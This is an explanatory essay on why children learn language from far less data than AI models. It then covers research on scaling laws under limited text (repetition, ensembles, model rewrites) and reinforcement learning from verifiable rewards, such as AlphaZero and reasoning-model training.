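Video from a camera on a child's head is closer to what a child experiences, but it is harder to use. In 2026 Meta, Stanford and two other universities set up the EgoBabyVLM challenge with about 1,000 hours of this video. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, models that combine vision and language had done well on clean, selected pictures but did worse than expected on this untidy footage. Sight can't be essential for learning language, though, because people born blind learn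 it too.

### Talking with people

Unlike a camera, a child can also ask questions. Caroline Rowland and colleagues published a framework in 2025 that centres on the child's own activity. Neuroscience News' *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* summarises it as saying that children learn language with all their senses while they move about and deal with other people, and that their pointing and crawling create chances to learn. For example, a toddler who points at a dog hears the word when she wants it.

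Learners who can choose their own data, for example by asking questions, could in principle need far less of it. Suppose a learner has to find the right one of 1,000 possible meanings. If someone else tests the meanings one at a time in random order, the search takes about 500 steps on average. If the learner can ask yes-or-no questions that halve the possibilities each time, ten are enough. Word learning is much messier than this example.

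Rowland's framework organises findings from many studies but gives no estimate of how much of the gap interaction accounts for. In *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, she suggests that developers may need to redesign their machines "from the ground up". That would follow if interaction accounts for most of the gap, which nobody has shown so far.

There is direct evidence that live interaction helps babies learn language. In a 2003 study by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, nine-month-old American babies spent twelve short sessions with adults who read and played with them in Mandarin. The babies learned to tell apart two Mandarin speech sounds that English speakers confuse. Babies who got the same material from a video or sound recording showed no measurable learning. The live person therefore made the difference, perhaps only by holding the babies' attention.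 But a language model processes all its training text anyway, so live interaction may not give it the same advantage.

The BabyLM organisers tried adding interaction to language-model training in 2025. In their own version, the student model, again GPT-2, read the start of a passage and continued it. A much larger teacher model then corrected the continuation for grammar, sense and relevance. The student trained first on the corrected passage, then on both continuations together to learn to prefer the teacher's. It averaged 54.1 on the language tasks. In the winning entry, which averaged 54.4, the teacher scored the student's stories and the student learned to raise its scores. Both results were slightly below the 55.4 of GPT-2 trained on plain text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the interactive entries did better than the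 text-only ones. The organisers have since stopped running separate contests for pictures and interaction, though entrants may still use either technique.

In these experiments, the teacher only marked the student's output. The student had no reason to say anything, couldn't ask for information, and gained nothing by being understood. This is a poor imitation of what Rowland describes, so the experiments' failure is only weak evidence against it.

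Adults in some societies speak to small children far less than adults in others, yet The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that the children learn to talk at the same rate, or nearly the same rate. Long one-to-one conversations therefore can't explain why children learn language so efficiently, although all these children still live among people they watch, follow and pester.

### A better learning method

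The examples so far kept the model the same and changed its experience. Since 2023, the BabyLM contest has instead limited the number of words and let entrants change almost everything else, including which text they use. The main contest allows up to 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten, and a smaller one allows up to 10 million.

In 2024, models that made more passes over their training text did better. This favoured teams with more computers and was unlike how children learn, so in 2025 the organisers limited training to about ten passes.

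The winner in 2024 was GPT-BERT, which combines two ways of learning from a sentence. GPT models predict each token from the ones before it, so they learn from every position but can't use the words that follow. BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. This makes use of the whole sentence, but the model learns only from the tokens that were hidden.

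GPT-BERT trains one network on both tasks. GPT predicts a token at the position before it, while BERT predicts it at the position of the gap, so GPT-BERT moves BERT's prediction back one position to let the same parameters serve both. It also inherits the design of LTG-BERT, which changes how the network relates words to one another and hides whole stretches of text instead of scattered tokens. Wilcox et al. (2025) recommend LTG-BERT as a starting point for anyone training on small amounts of text.

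The 2025 contest used both GPT-2 and GPT-BERT as models to beat, with these average scores on the language tasks:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On this set of tasks, a better method improved results more than a tenfold increase in data did. None of the changes to the input helped nearly as much. The organisers describe GPT-2 as a naive baseline, so some of the difference may come from better training settings. Those are also part of the method, but improving them is an easy gain that can't be repeated.

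A factor of ten is also only a small part of the gap between children and models, which Frank put at 1,000 to 100,000, or three to five factors of ten. Progress since 2024 has been slow. In the 100-million-word contest of 2025, no new entry matched GPT-BERT on the language tasks. In the smaller contest, a model whose training focused on hiding the words it found hardest to predict beat GPT-BERT by one point. Many entrants ordered their text from easy to hard, but this helped less than changing the network or its training task, as in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Gul and colleagues kept GPT-BERT as the model to beat in the 2026 contest.

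Children may also learn more from each sentence by replaying it in their heads. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* describes models that Princeton researchers trained on recordings from children's first thousand days. The models learned little until the researchers had them replay short clips, in imitation of how the brain is thought to strengthen memories. Learning then improved markedly, and the models came to recognise thousands of words. If children do something similar, they train on more words than they hear.

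A large language model can pick up a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The BabyLM organisers wanted to test their entries on this but gave up, because models trained on so little text have so far been unable to do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the parts of a network that this ability depends on appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is about five to nine times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered, so children must either build this ability from far less language or get it from another source.

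### Whether the tests are fair

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries trained on at most 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on vastly more text. For the grammar that BLiMP tests, a machine needs no more words than an adult has encountered, so the thousandfold gap largely disappears.

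The same small models scored below both people and Llama on GLUE, a set of tests of understanding that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also did poorly on a test of whether a model can detect when a speaker in a conversation says too little or goes off topic. This kind of skill improved with more training, but after 100 million words it was still well below that of children.

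In some ways the comparison favors the model. Its text comes with the words already separated and spelled the same way each time, while a baby has to find the words in continuous sound. The model is also tested on choosing the better of two sentences, which is easier than producing one. Without these advantages, the small models would look worse. Fairer tests shrink the gap for grammar but probably widen it for everything that involves using language with other people.

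### What a genome can pass on

Children may need so few words because evolution has already done the pretraining, over hundreds of millions of years, and childhood is only the final adjustment. Cotra's evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, gives a rough idea of how much computation that pretraining would represent. Inheritance clearly matters somehow, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home hears much the same speech as a child would and doesn't learn to talk.

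But pretraining a language model produces a set of parameters, and a child can inherit only what fits in its genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries at most two bits, which limits the whole genome to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Llama 3.1's parameters take up about a thousand times as much.

A full list of the brain's connections would take far more information than the genome can hold. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so listing where each of 10^14 synapses leads would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times the size of the genome, and recording the strength of each connection would take still more. Most of the genome isn't available for this anyway, because natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of it, and that tenth also has to build the rest of the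 body.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain individually, the way a copy of Llama inherits every parameter, but it can still pass on skills, because a short rule can specify many connections that follow a pattern. A foal can walk within hours of birth, though its genome is no larger than a child's.

The bottleneck doesn't rule out inherited grammar either. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 1.5 megabytes, which is tiny beside the genome, and that the grammar alone takes up only about 700 bits. The vocabulary isn't inherited, since a baby adopted into another country learns the language spoken there, but some general expectations about how sentences work could be. Still, the small models had no grammar built in and learned most of what BLiMP tests, so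 a learner doesn't need such expectations, even if they would help it get by on fewer words.

A recipe for learning fits most easily through the bottleneck. The genome could specify an architecture, meaning which kinds of cell connect to which and in what repeated pattern, and the rules by which a synapse grows stronger or weaker. The corresponding instructions for a language model are short. A basic program to set up and train GPT-2 takes a few hundred lines of code, excluding standard libraries, and produces 124 million parameters. GPT-2 and GPT-BERT differ only in instructions of this sort.

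Drives would also take up little room. Babies seek out faces, voices and anything surprising, and such drives determine what data the learner gets. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* describes a test of this idea at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Researchers trained simulated robots to carry out spoken-style commands. Robots rewarded only for success completed 41 per cent of the tasks, while those also rewarded for encountering surprises and moving in new ways completed 85.1 per cent after the same number of training rounds. The commands were simple, and simulated robots are very different from babies, but adding two terms to the scoring more than doubled the success rate.

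If evolution did the pretraining, it mostly searched for a good way to learn. More text can't substitute for such a method, so laboratories would have to find their own. That is a problem of algorithms, although large amounts of computing might help them search.

### Where this leaves the explanations

Of the proposed explanations, the idea that children hear better words has fared worst. A language model learned less from the speech children hear than from subtitles and stories. Adding pictures or a teacher to an ordinary language model hasn't helped either, but nobody has yet tested a learner that has a body, wants things and can get them by talking. That experiment may not be feasible yet, and there is no large collection of recorded human interaction to use instead.

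The explanation with the strongest evidence is that children have a better learning method, but known improvements in method account for perhaps a factor of ten in a 1,000- to 100,000-fold gap. Inheritance is the hardest explanation to test because every child has a genome, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers may only be able to find out what children inherit by writing a program that learns language from as few words.

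Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks today's models are good at finding patterns but don't acquire common sense or a grasp of physics and people as a baby does. Frank's group has begun to test whether a different kind of model would. In 2026, DonanımHaber reports, the group trained a new type of model on headcam footage from the earlier work, and the model was better at learning about causes and how scenes change over time. Because the footage was the same, the improvement had to come from how the model learned.

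## What extra computation can gain from a fixed amount of text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and people add to it slowly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at about 3 per cent a year, while the compute that developers spend on training grows fourfold. Many researchers conclude that text will soon limit progress. They reason as follows:

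1. Training compute grows about fourfold a year.
2. By Chinchilla's rule, making good use of four times the compute takes twice the parameters and twice the tokens, so the demand for text doubles every year.
3. At 3 per cent a year, the supply of human text takes 23 years to double.
4. Once a developer has trained on all the available text, more compute does little good.

The last step is doubtful because Chinchilla's law describes models trained on each text once. A developer with spare compute can also repeat the text, train several models on it, or have a model rewrite it. If these methods gain a lot, more compute or better methods can partly make up for a shortage of text.

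### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small models on unusually large amounts of text. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock. The estimate of 300 trillion already allows for repeating text during training, so multiplying it by the gains from repetition would count those gains twice.

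In 2025 Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of this stock. If the largest training sets double every year from that size, they will reach 100 trillion tokens in late 2026, 300 trillion in 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2030. Some companies keep their totals secret and may already train on more.

The first forecast is hard to judge because it depends on which text counts as high-quality. But by 2026, many researchers were writing as if good text had already become scarce. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck". Their evidence is that developers now filter web text aggressively, train repeatedly on the best parts and finish with special collections on subjects such as mathematics. They acknowledge that raw text is still abundant. Developers might do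 this just because it produces better models, so these practices show that good text is valuable, but not that developers have run out of it.

The shortage is also uneven. Most languages have thousands of times less text than English, and collections of mathematics or code are often far too small to use up a large compute budget. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) therefore fits a scaling law for training sets that combine one unlimited source of data with others that are very scarce.

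### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. In their largest comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through the same 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of an identical model trained on a single pass through 178 billion tokens.

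They fitted a formula for what repeated text is worth:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. While R is small, an extra pass is worth almost as much as the same amount of new text. As R grows, the total approaches a ceiling of (1 + R*)U, or about 16 times the unique text.

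| Passes through the text | Worth in passes through fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

In a smaller experiment, a single pass through the text left much unlearned. For 100 million tokens, the recommended model under Chinchilla's law has about 7 million parameters. The researchers got the best results with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 passes, which cut the loss by more than half but took about 7,000 times the compute.

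In the same study, adding Python code to a limited amount of English text helped on English-language tasks as much as having up to twice as many tokens would have.

Muennighoff and colleagues pointed out a fault in their own formula. Under it, extra passes can become worthless but never harmful, yet some of their models got worse with more training. One model trained for 44 passes ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicts. These models were overfitting, which means they memorised accidental details of the training text instead of learning patterns that also hold in new text.

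### Unlimited compute, limited text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with limited text and unlimited compute. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training settings, extra passes over the text and extra parameters first lowered the loss, then raised it. The lowest loss with these settings was about 3.75.

Their first improvement was stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps increasing it. The best setting for their larger models was about 30 times the usual strength. With it, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.

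They then trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different text order, and combined their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, often does better than one model because its members pick up different patterns and make different mistakes. As both the number of models and their size increase, the curve levels off at 3.17.

To express these gains as text, Kim and colleagues calculated how many tokens the usual method would need to reach the same loss:

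| Method | Largest model or ensemble they trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model | 2.09 times as much text | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is for an infinitely large ensemble. The best ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, which means training one model on text that another model, or an ensemble, has written. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models wrote new text, and a single model of that size trained on a mixture of the new text and the original 200 million tokens. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model. When just one 300-million-parameter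 model wrote the new text, a new model of the same design trained with that text could still outperform the model that wrote it.

The researchers also tried the methods on a model that Meta had already trained, using 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the whole collection with standard settings scored 39.2. Not all of this saving in data came from the ensemble. Smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6 to 34.5 on the same 4 billion tokens, so the standard settings were far from the best ones.

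How long these savings can delay a shortage of text depends on how fast demand grows. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the saving stays at about the same factor however much text there is. If so, a method that needs 5.17 times less text postpones a shortage by about 2.4 years when demand doubles every year, after which developers would need another improvement of the same size.

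The gain also takes much more compute. From the reported settings, the ensemble of five used about 10^20 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what Chinchilla's rule would prescribe for 200 million tokens. The same treatment of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and even a quarter of that would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A laboratory could probably get part of the gain for much less, but at this scale it would run out of money for compute long before its models had learned everything they could from its text.

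### Fresh text and derived text in one law

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extend the Chinchilla law to cover derived tokens, which a developer makes from existing text by repeating or rewriting it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD')^b

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D' the number of derived ones. The new quantity, η, is the average worth of a derived token, where 1 means as good as a fresh token and 0 means worthless. With no derived tokens, the formula is the ordinary Chinchilla law.

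Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh and 120 billion derived tokens, which took more than 250,000 hours of H100 time. They found that η falls as a developer adds derived tokens, and fitted this curve:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*)), where r = D'/D

For repetition, r is the number of extra passes, and the formula is the same as Muennighoff's. The difference is that R* is no longer a constant:

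R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Both exponents are negative, so derived text loses its value sooner when the model is larger or already has plenty of fresh tokens per parameter. Keeping R* constant made errors about 40 per cent larger on the researchers' own runs.

For repetition, the fitted values are log K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. The logarithm must be natural. The paper's appendix describes the fit in powers of e, and base ten would let a 600-million-parameter model gain the equivalent of six million fresh passes. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ceiling for a model of that size is:

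ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(600,000,000) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38

So R* is about 4.0, and repeating the text forever is worth at most four extra passes through fresh text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the last term is 9.29 and R* falls to about 1.5. For paraphrasing, the fitted values are log K = 30.50, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30, which give ceilings of about 0.7 and 0.03.

With the paper's other constants, the same formulas give the losses:

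| At 20 fresh tokens per parameter | 600 million parameters | 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tokens | 12 billion | 140 billion |
| R* for repetition | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| R* for paraphrasing | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Loss after one pass | 2.71 | 1.92 |
| Lowest loss from repeating the text | 2.36 | 1.84 |
| Loss with unlimited fresh text | 2.02 | 1.69 |

Qin and colleagues use the three losses to define which resource limits a training run:

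- A run is compute-bound while its loss is between the one-pass loss and the lowest loss from derived text. Spending more compute on derived tokens still helps.
- It is data-bound when derived tokens have reached their ceiling. Only fresh text can then bring the loss down towards the value for unlimited text.
- It is model-bound when even fresh text no longer helps and only a larger model would.

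According to this table, repetition can lower the smaller model's loss by 0.34 but the larger model's by only 0.08. As models grow, they become data-bound sooner.

The definitions are useful, but the names "model-bound" and "data-bound" can mislead. A larger model takes more compute to train, so a developer with a model-bound run may really be short of compute. A run is data-bound only relative to a particular way of making derived text. If a developer has repeated a text until further repetition doesn't help, an ensemble might still lower the loss, so the limit is partly the method.

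### How far to trust the extrapolation

Qin and colleagues trained no model with more than 600 million parameters, so every figure in the right-hand column is an extrapolation. They tested the law by fitting it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8 per cent, which is good for predicting loss in general but about twice the 4 per cent gain predicted from repetition at 7 billion parameters.

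Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model allows a check of Qin's formula at a larger size. The formula predicts a loss about 2 per cent higher for four passes through 44 billion tokens than for one pass through 178 billion. The measured difference was 0.5 per cent. The check is only rough, because the two groups used different text and model designs. But repetition worked better in this large run than the small models suggest, so it's too early to conclude that large models gain almost nothing from it.

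The forecast for paraphrasing is even less certain. The ceiling falls from 0.7 to 0.03 because of a steep exponent fitted to small models, all trained on paraphrases from a single rewriting model. A better rewriting model might produce a different exponent.

### When repetition does harm

Qin's formula keeps Muennighoff's assumption that extra passes never make a model worse. Lovelace and colleagues drop it. In their simplest formula, repeated tokens count in full as training data, but each extra pass adds a penalty to the loss:

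penalty = P × R × N/U

R is again the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens, while P measures how prone the training method is to overfitting. The penalty is greatest for a large model with little text. In the most detailed formula, each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. Past a certain compute budget, it is better to train a larger model for fewer passes.

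They tested this advice by training the models that three different laws recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended using extra compute for more passes over the text rather than for larger models. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to some constants in the 2023 law. These came from Hoffmann's training runs and fitted Muennighoff's single-pass runs poorly. When the constants are fitted to Muennighoff's runs instead, both sets of experiments favour larger models.

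Whether repetition does harm also depends on regularisation. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the usual strength, the penalty fell by about 70 per cent. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay for their runs, which may be why a formula without a penalty fitted them well. But even with the best weight decay, Kim's single models did best after 8 to 16 passes, so regularisation delays overfitting but does not prevent it.

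Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, object to a different part of the formula, the plus sign between the parameter term and the data term, which Videau and colleagues also criticised. In Xu's experiments, going from 100 to 400 million unique tokens helped large models more than small ones, which a sum of the two terms can't represent. Xu's replacement combines the terms so that whichever is scarcer matters more, and its typical error on their runs was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla form. Like Qin's main finding, this implies that a shortage of fresh text hurts large models most.

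Xu and colleagues also tried a new kind of regularisation, training their models on both the original text and a copy with random tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens and had seemed to learn more from scarce text than ordinary models. Most of that advantage had come from using too little weight decay for the ordinary model. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42.

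The laws differ most in their predictions for unlimited text. Kim's fitted curves put the lowest possible loss at about 1.9, Qin's at 1.35 and Xu's at 0.31. Differences in tokens and text could explain some of the gap, but Kim and Xu took their text from the same web collection. All three formulas fit small experiments reasonably well, but today's largest models would have little to gain from more text if the floor were 1.9 and a great deal to gain if it were 0.31. Researchers can use small experiments with scarce text to find the better training method, but not yet to predict how much a shortage of text will hold back a large laboratory.

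### Having a model rewrite the text

A developer can also have a language model rewrite each web page as, say, a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues report in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) that such rewrites are now a standard ingredient of training text.

Unlike Qin and colleagues, they count the computation used to produce the rewritten text. By the usual estimate, the rewriter uses 2 FLOP per parameter to read each original token and another 2 to write each new one. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, producing and training on a rewritten token takes about two thirds more computation than training on a natural one.

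Their most informative experiment started with 5 billion tokens of web text. They trained a rewriter on this text, had it rewrite the same text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model outperformed the best model trained on the originals alone, no matter how many times they were repeated in training. It also outperformed its rewriter.

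Rewriting can help even though the rewriter knew only what was in the 5 billion tokens, because a model never learns everything its text contains. For example, an encyclopedia sentence that names a king and then his birthplace gives practice in predicting the birthplace from the king. Rewritten as a question about who was born there, it gives practice in predicting the king from the birthplace. The extra compute goes into presenting the same facts in more ways.

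The result doesn't directly contradict Qin's pessimism about paraphrasing. A 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens has fewer than two tokens per parameter, and at that ratio Qin's formula puts the ceiling for paraphrases at nearly four times the original text. The formula's ceiling for plain repetition is higher, at almost six times. But Roberts and colleagues combined rewriting with repetition, which Qin and colleagues hadn't tested.

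### The danger of training on a model's own output

Training on text written by a model can also make the next model worse, a problem that researchers call model collapse. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents cannot learn it, and neither can any model trained only on the second one's output. Over several generations, rare facts and unusual styles disappear.

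The remedy is to keep the human text. In Kim's distillation experiments, each new model trained on both the original and the generated tokens, and it improved instead of collapsing. Rewriting gives some extra protection, because each rewrite is based on a human document. Too much rewritten text can still do harm. In one of Roberts's comparisons, a mixture with 32 per cent rewrites gave a lower loss on general web text than mixtures with none, 50 per cent or 100 per cent. A model trained mostly on text rewritten as tables and tutorials is less well prepared for ordinary web pages.

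Developers can keep human text only if they can recognise it. Roberts and colleagues used web pages collected before 2023 to limit the machine-written text among their originals. It is harder to tell whether a person wrote a newer page, so the supply of text known to be human-written may be growing by even less than 3 per cent a year.

### What a stronger rewriter adds

In a second set of experiments, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites by SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. They trained new models with 10^22 FLOP each, about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute, and measured their loss in bits per byte on text from 16 sources. Average loss was 1.061 for a model trained on natural text alone and 0.983 for one trained with 32 per cent rewrites. SmolLM2 averaged 0.972, but the model trained with rewrites beat it on 10 of the 16 sources. A rewriter's ability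 therefore doesn't strictly limit the models trained on its rewrites.

The gains were uneven. On Wikipedia articles, rewrites lowered the loss only from 0.726 to 0.716. On a collection of code in 100 programming languages, they lowered it from 1.106 to 0.694, a drop that accounts for a third of the average improvement. For mathematics and code, the best training text at larger budgets consisted entirely of rewrites.

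The likely reason, according to Roberts and colleagues, is that SmolLM2 had been trained on special collections of mathematics and code that were better than anything in the web text it was rewriting. When it turned a web page into a mathematics lesson, it could add what it had learned from those collections. Much of the gain in these subjects therefore came from human text outside the web pages.

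A small laboratory can use this to benefit from text it doesn't have. But part of the gain comes from those 11 trillion tokens, which somebody had to collect first, so it overstates how much more can be learned from the world's stock of text. A company training the most capable model so far has no stronger rewriter to learn from. Its situation is closer to the experiment with 5 billion tokens, where rewriting helped a model learn more of what the text already contained but could not supply facts that nobody had written down.

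## Learning by acting, in software and in the physical world

A system that acts can discover things that nobody has written down. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If a computer can both make the attempts and score them, more compute means more data. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a shortage of text will halt progress.

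### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, but no human games and no advice on strategy. It learned in a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. At each position, a neural network gives every move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search program uses these numbers to try out promising continuations, then picks a move.
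2. When the game ends, the rules settle the score: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training shifts the network's predicted result towards the real one, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
4. The improved network plays the next games.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing. AlphaZero also learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method.

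For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate data by playing games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero learned much less from each game than a person does, but this hardly mattered, because one chip could play a game in about four seconds.

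Chess suits this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Simulation needs only compute, and the result of a game is always clear. A program that plays itself also has an opponent of exactly its own strength, so even a beginner wins some games. Because the search suggests better moves throughout the game, the network can learn from every position as well as from the final result.

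However, DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The method is general, but it needs exact rules and a score for each new task, and most human work has neither.

### Attempt, check, adjust

Some tasks outside games do have a reliable check. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, owe much of their skill at mathematics and programming to training on such tasks. A common version works like this:

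1. Attempt: the model writes 16 solutions to the same problem. They differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives.
2. Check: a program marks each solution 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Adjust: the training program subtracts the average mark from each mark. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes every token in the right solutions more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable.

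If all 16 solutions are right or all are wrong, every adjusted mark is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

AlphaZero started from random play, but a language model can't start from random text. A network that picks at random from 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. According to Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, this is why developers always start reinforcement learning from a model that has already trained on text. Reinforcement learning therefore adds to human-written text but doesn't replace it.

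People also have to supply the problems. In the experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), using more compute meant going through the same 52,000 or so mathematics problems again, with new attempts each time.

### The information in a verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

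bits per attempt = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

An attempt that can only succeed or fail gives at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50 per cent. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a success gives 6.6 bits because it is so unexpected, but each failure gives only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

In ordinary training, every token of text provides a signal. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, compares this with reinforcement learning in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information when training begins and about 3 bits for most of the run. He also estimates that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and an attempt at a long software task about a million. The table uses his figures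 to compare attempts with the same number of tokens of text.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Text carries this many times more, for attempts of 10,000 tokens | For attempts of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 370,000 | 37 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 2.6 million | 260 million |

The disadvantage grows as the tasks get longer. A model that trains on month-long projects would get at most one bit from each.

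Ord concludes that reinforcement learning will make models much better at the tasks developers choose, but not at much else. Training on text covered everything people write about and gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that their developers hadn't expected. He thinks such surprises will become rarer as developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

He cautions that the bit counts are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. A checker that gives partial credit could provide more than one bit. And a lot of text is hardly worth learning, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

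### A few relevant bits

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reply in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that reinforcement learning separates relevant features from irrelevant ones better than training on worked solutions does. A worked solution doesn't mark which features of the text made it correct, so the model also learns the phrasing and layout. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success are rewarded repeatedly, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out over many attempts.

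Researchers tested this by freezing a model with about 7 billion parameters and training only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Before this training, the model scored 76 per cent on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

| Numbers that training could change | Reinforcement learning | Training on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

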